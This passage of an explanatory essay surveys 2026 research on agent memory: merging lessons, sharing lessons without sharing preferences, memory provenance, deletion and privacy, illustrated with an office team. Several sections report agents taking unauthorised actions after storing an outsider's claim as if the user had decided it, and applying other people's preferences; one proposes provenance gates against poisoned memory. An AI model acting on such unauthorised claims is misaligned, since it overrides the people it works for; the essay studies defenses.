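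A large count doesn't prove that a rule is right, either. Jayaram and colleagues run a memory system in IBM products that extracts lessons from an agent's past tasks and merges similar ones. One lesson, drawn from many tasks, was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The researchers had to rewrite the lesson by hand.

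### Sharing lessons without sharing tastes

A correction can contain both a lesson that helps everyone and a preference that belongs to one person. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that gives each user their own agent and separates shared lessons from personal preferences.

1. Each agent extracts reusable lessons from its user's history and replaces personal details with an instruction to look up the current user's preference.
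2. A second step merges these lessons into a pool that all the agents share.
3. For a new task, the agent retrieves up to five lessons from its own store and the shared pool.
4. It looks up preferences separately, and the software lets it search only those of its own user.

In the office, the shared lesson would be "check how long the reader wants the document", while "600 words" would stay in Ben's store.

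Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with agents that learned only from their own users, using four models. ShareMem raised the share of correct steps in web navigation by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. In a test of personal services such as deliveries and travel, average success rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Scores for following a user's coding rules rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Sharing helped most when an agent had no experience of a website, and the benefit disappeared when its own user's history already covered almost every site.

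The researchers also let agents search other people's preferences, but labeled whose they were and told the agents not to apply them to the current user. Agents still sometimes used the wrong person's preference, which accounted for about 3.4% of the failures in which they had seen other people's preferences, and nearly 11% for one model in the coding test. Labels therefore protect people less well than software that never retrieves another person's preferences.

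ShareMem does not cover rules that one person sets for others. Ana's 200-word rule also applies when Ben drafts a client report, so it is neither a general lesson nor a personal preference. An office would need a third store for team rules, which only the people responsible for each kind of document could change.

### One memory for many agents

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much agents with fixed weights can learn from a shared memory. Their agents handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, an agent learned whether it had succeeded. In one version of the test, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote a rule for what to do in that situation, which agents could retrieve in later conversations.

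| Model | No memory | Learning from success or failure | Learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

These are average success rates over all four attempts. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 requests on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth. The rules also helped other models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the memory Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with Mistral Large's.

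Tablan and colleagues tested their own company's system under favourable conditions. The same requests came back four times and the feedback was always right, so they didn't test how it handles mistaken corrections. An agent must not weaken a rule marked as verified, and has to record any contrary experience in a separate note. This stops one bad conversation from overwriting a good rule, but if the "verified" rule came from a mistaken colleague, it would also keep that rule in force until someone read the notes.

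A shared memory also spreads a mistake to every agent that uses it, but the team has to correct the mistake in only one place.

### Stating a preference instead of leaving the system to infer it

People often correct an output without explaining the general rule behind the correction. In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation helps. Their system keeps a written policy for each person on what to remember from conversations with them, such as a manager's final decisions or an engineer's key figures. It revises these policies every week using the user's feedback.

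The researchers tested it on five invented ten-week stories, each with six recurring people. With explicit feedback, the user corrected wrong answers and stated what the system should remember. With implicit feedback, the user gave only the right answers, and the system had to infer the preference.

| | Explicit feedback | Implicit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive policy changes that moved towards the user's preference | 56.8% | 37.1% |
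| Agreement with the preference after ten weeks | 95.0% | 63.3% |

With implicit feedback, 46.1% of substantive changes moved away from the preference, and fewer moved towards it. An assistant that guessed a standing rule from Ben's edits could get worse as it learned. The policies in this test covered what to remember, not how to write, but the assistant could avoid the same kind of guess by asking Ben, "Do you want all your notes to be this long?"

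The system did not always follow the right policy after learning it. Even with explicit feedback, it left out only 20% of the details it should have ignored, compared with 11% for a system without policies. It answered 84.4% of questions correctly on average, up from 80.0%, but the gain was only about 1.5 points in a larger test with 20 stories.

Chen and colleagues also found that 35.2% of the top five memories retrieved for a question were about the wrong person, often because several people had discussed the same topic. Ana, Ben and Chloe all talk about report length, so the assistant should filter entries by person and document before it searches for similar wording.

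### Keeping the source through every summary

A summary can omit who wanted what. Suppose a client suggests 600-word reports in an email, and the assistant stores "Reports should be 600 words." That note doesn't show whether the client suggested the length or Ana decided it, so the assistant may later treat an outsider's suggestion as the team's own wish.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, made in one by the user and in the other by a source with no authority to decide the matter. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system sometimes stored a claim as if its source had more authority than it did. The other combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

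The remedy starts when the system writes the memory. When the researchers told models to keep the claim in question, the models gave it too much authority in 55.8% of cases. This fell to 9.9% when the models also had to record who made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it.

In a further test, the system traced each memory to the message that supported it and labelled it with one of three levels of authority. A memory could authorise an action, serve only as evidence, or provide background that the system needed the user's approval to act on. For example, a calendar can show that Tuesday is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then. The labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. Success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%, so the reduction did not come from blocking ordinary work.

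The labels in this test distinguished users from other sources but didn't identify individual users. For Ana and Ben, the assistant would also have to record which account each correction came from and check the account holder's role before applying it.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, propose that every summary carry the source tags of everything that went into it. Software outside the model would check these tags before any consequential action and require the owner's approval if they fail the check. They have not yet tested the design in deployment. A likely difficulty is that a single outside email in a conversation could make everything derived from that conversation require approval, and people who see too many requests may approve them without reading.

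Provenance is also easy to lose by accident. An early version of the IBM system rebuilt the details of each merged lesson from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of supporting lessons. Jayaram and colleagues now automatically test whether the totals before and after merging match.

Deletion also needs the links between summaries and their sources. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that deleting a record does not remove the summaries or trained weights that came from it. If the assistant has merged Ben's entry into "The team likes detailed documents", it must find that summary and rewrite it without his entry. LiSA only partly supports this because each broad rule lists all the reports from the day it was produced, so removing one report could mean rewriting every rule from that day.

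### What the records cost

A record that makes a correction traceable can also expose private information about the person who gave it. Ben wants sentences instead of tables because he uses a screen reader, and that reason reveals something about his health. The assistant needs to store his instruction, but his colleagues don't need to see the reason for it.

A full history would also show how often Ben had objected, changed his mind or been wrong. If Ana could use it to judge his work, he might stop correcting the assistant, and the team would lose what he knows about the client's template. The office can show people the rules that affect them and whom to ask about each one, but restrict access to individual histories and bar their use in appraisals. Replacing names with codes would help in a large organisation, but in a team of three everyone could guess who had asked for 600 words.

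Keeping withdrawn entries creates a similar problem, since Ben may want the assistant to forget what he said. The assistant could erase the text and keep only the dates and a note that an entry existed. The team would still know that a rule had changed, but could no longer check exactly what it had required. Before erasing the text, the assistant would have to update any summaries that depended on it.

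Old rules cause trouble even when they were once correct. The IBM system could not mark a lesson as outdated or contradicted, and Jayaram and colleagues would not leave such a memory running unattended without that ability. They note that some other systems resolve contradictions by keeping the most recent value. In a team, that would let Ben replace Ana's rule just by correcting the assistant after her.

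A better signal that a rule needs review is a change in the reason for it. The assistant can recheck the risk table when the client issues a new template, and if Ana leaves, it can ask her successor whether client reports should still be 200 words. Review dates can catch changes the assistant cannot notice. Not every rule should have one, though, because Ben should not have to explain every six months that he still uses a screen reader.
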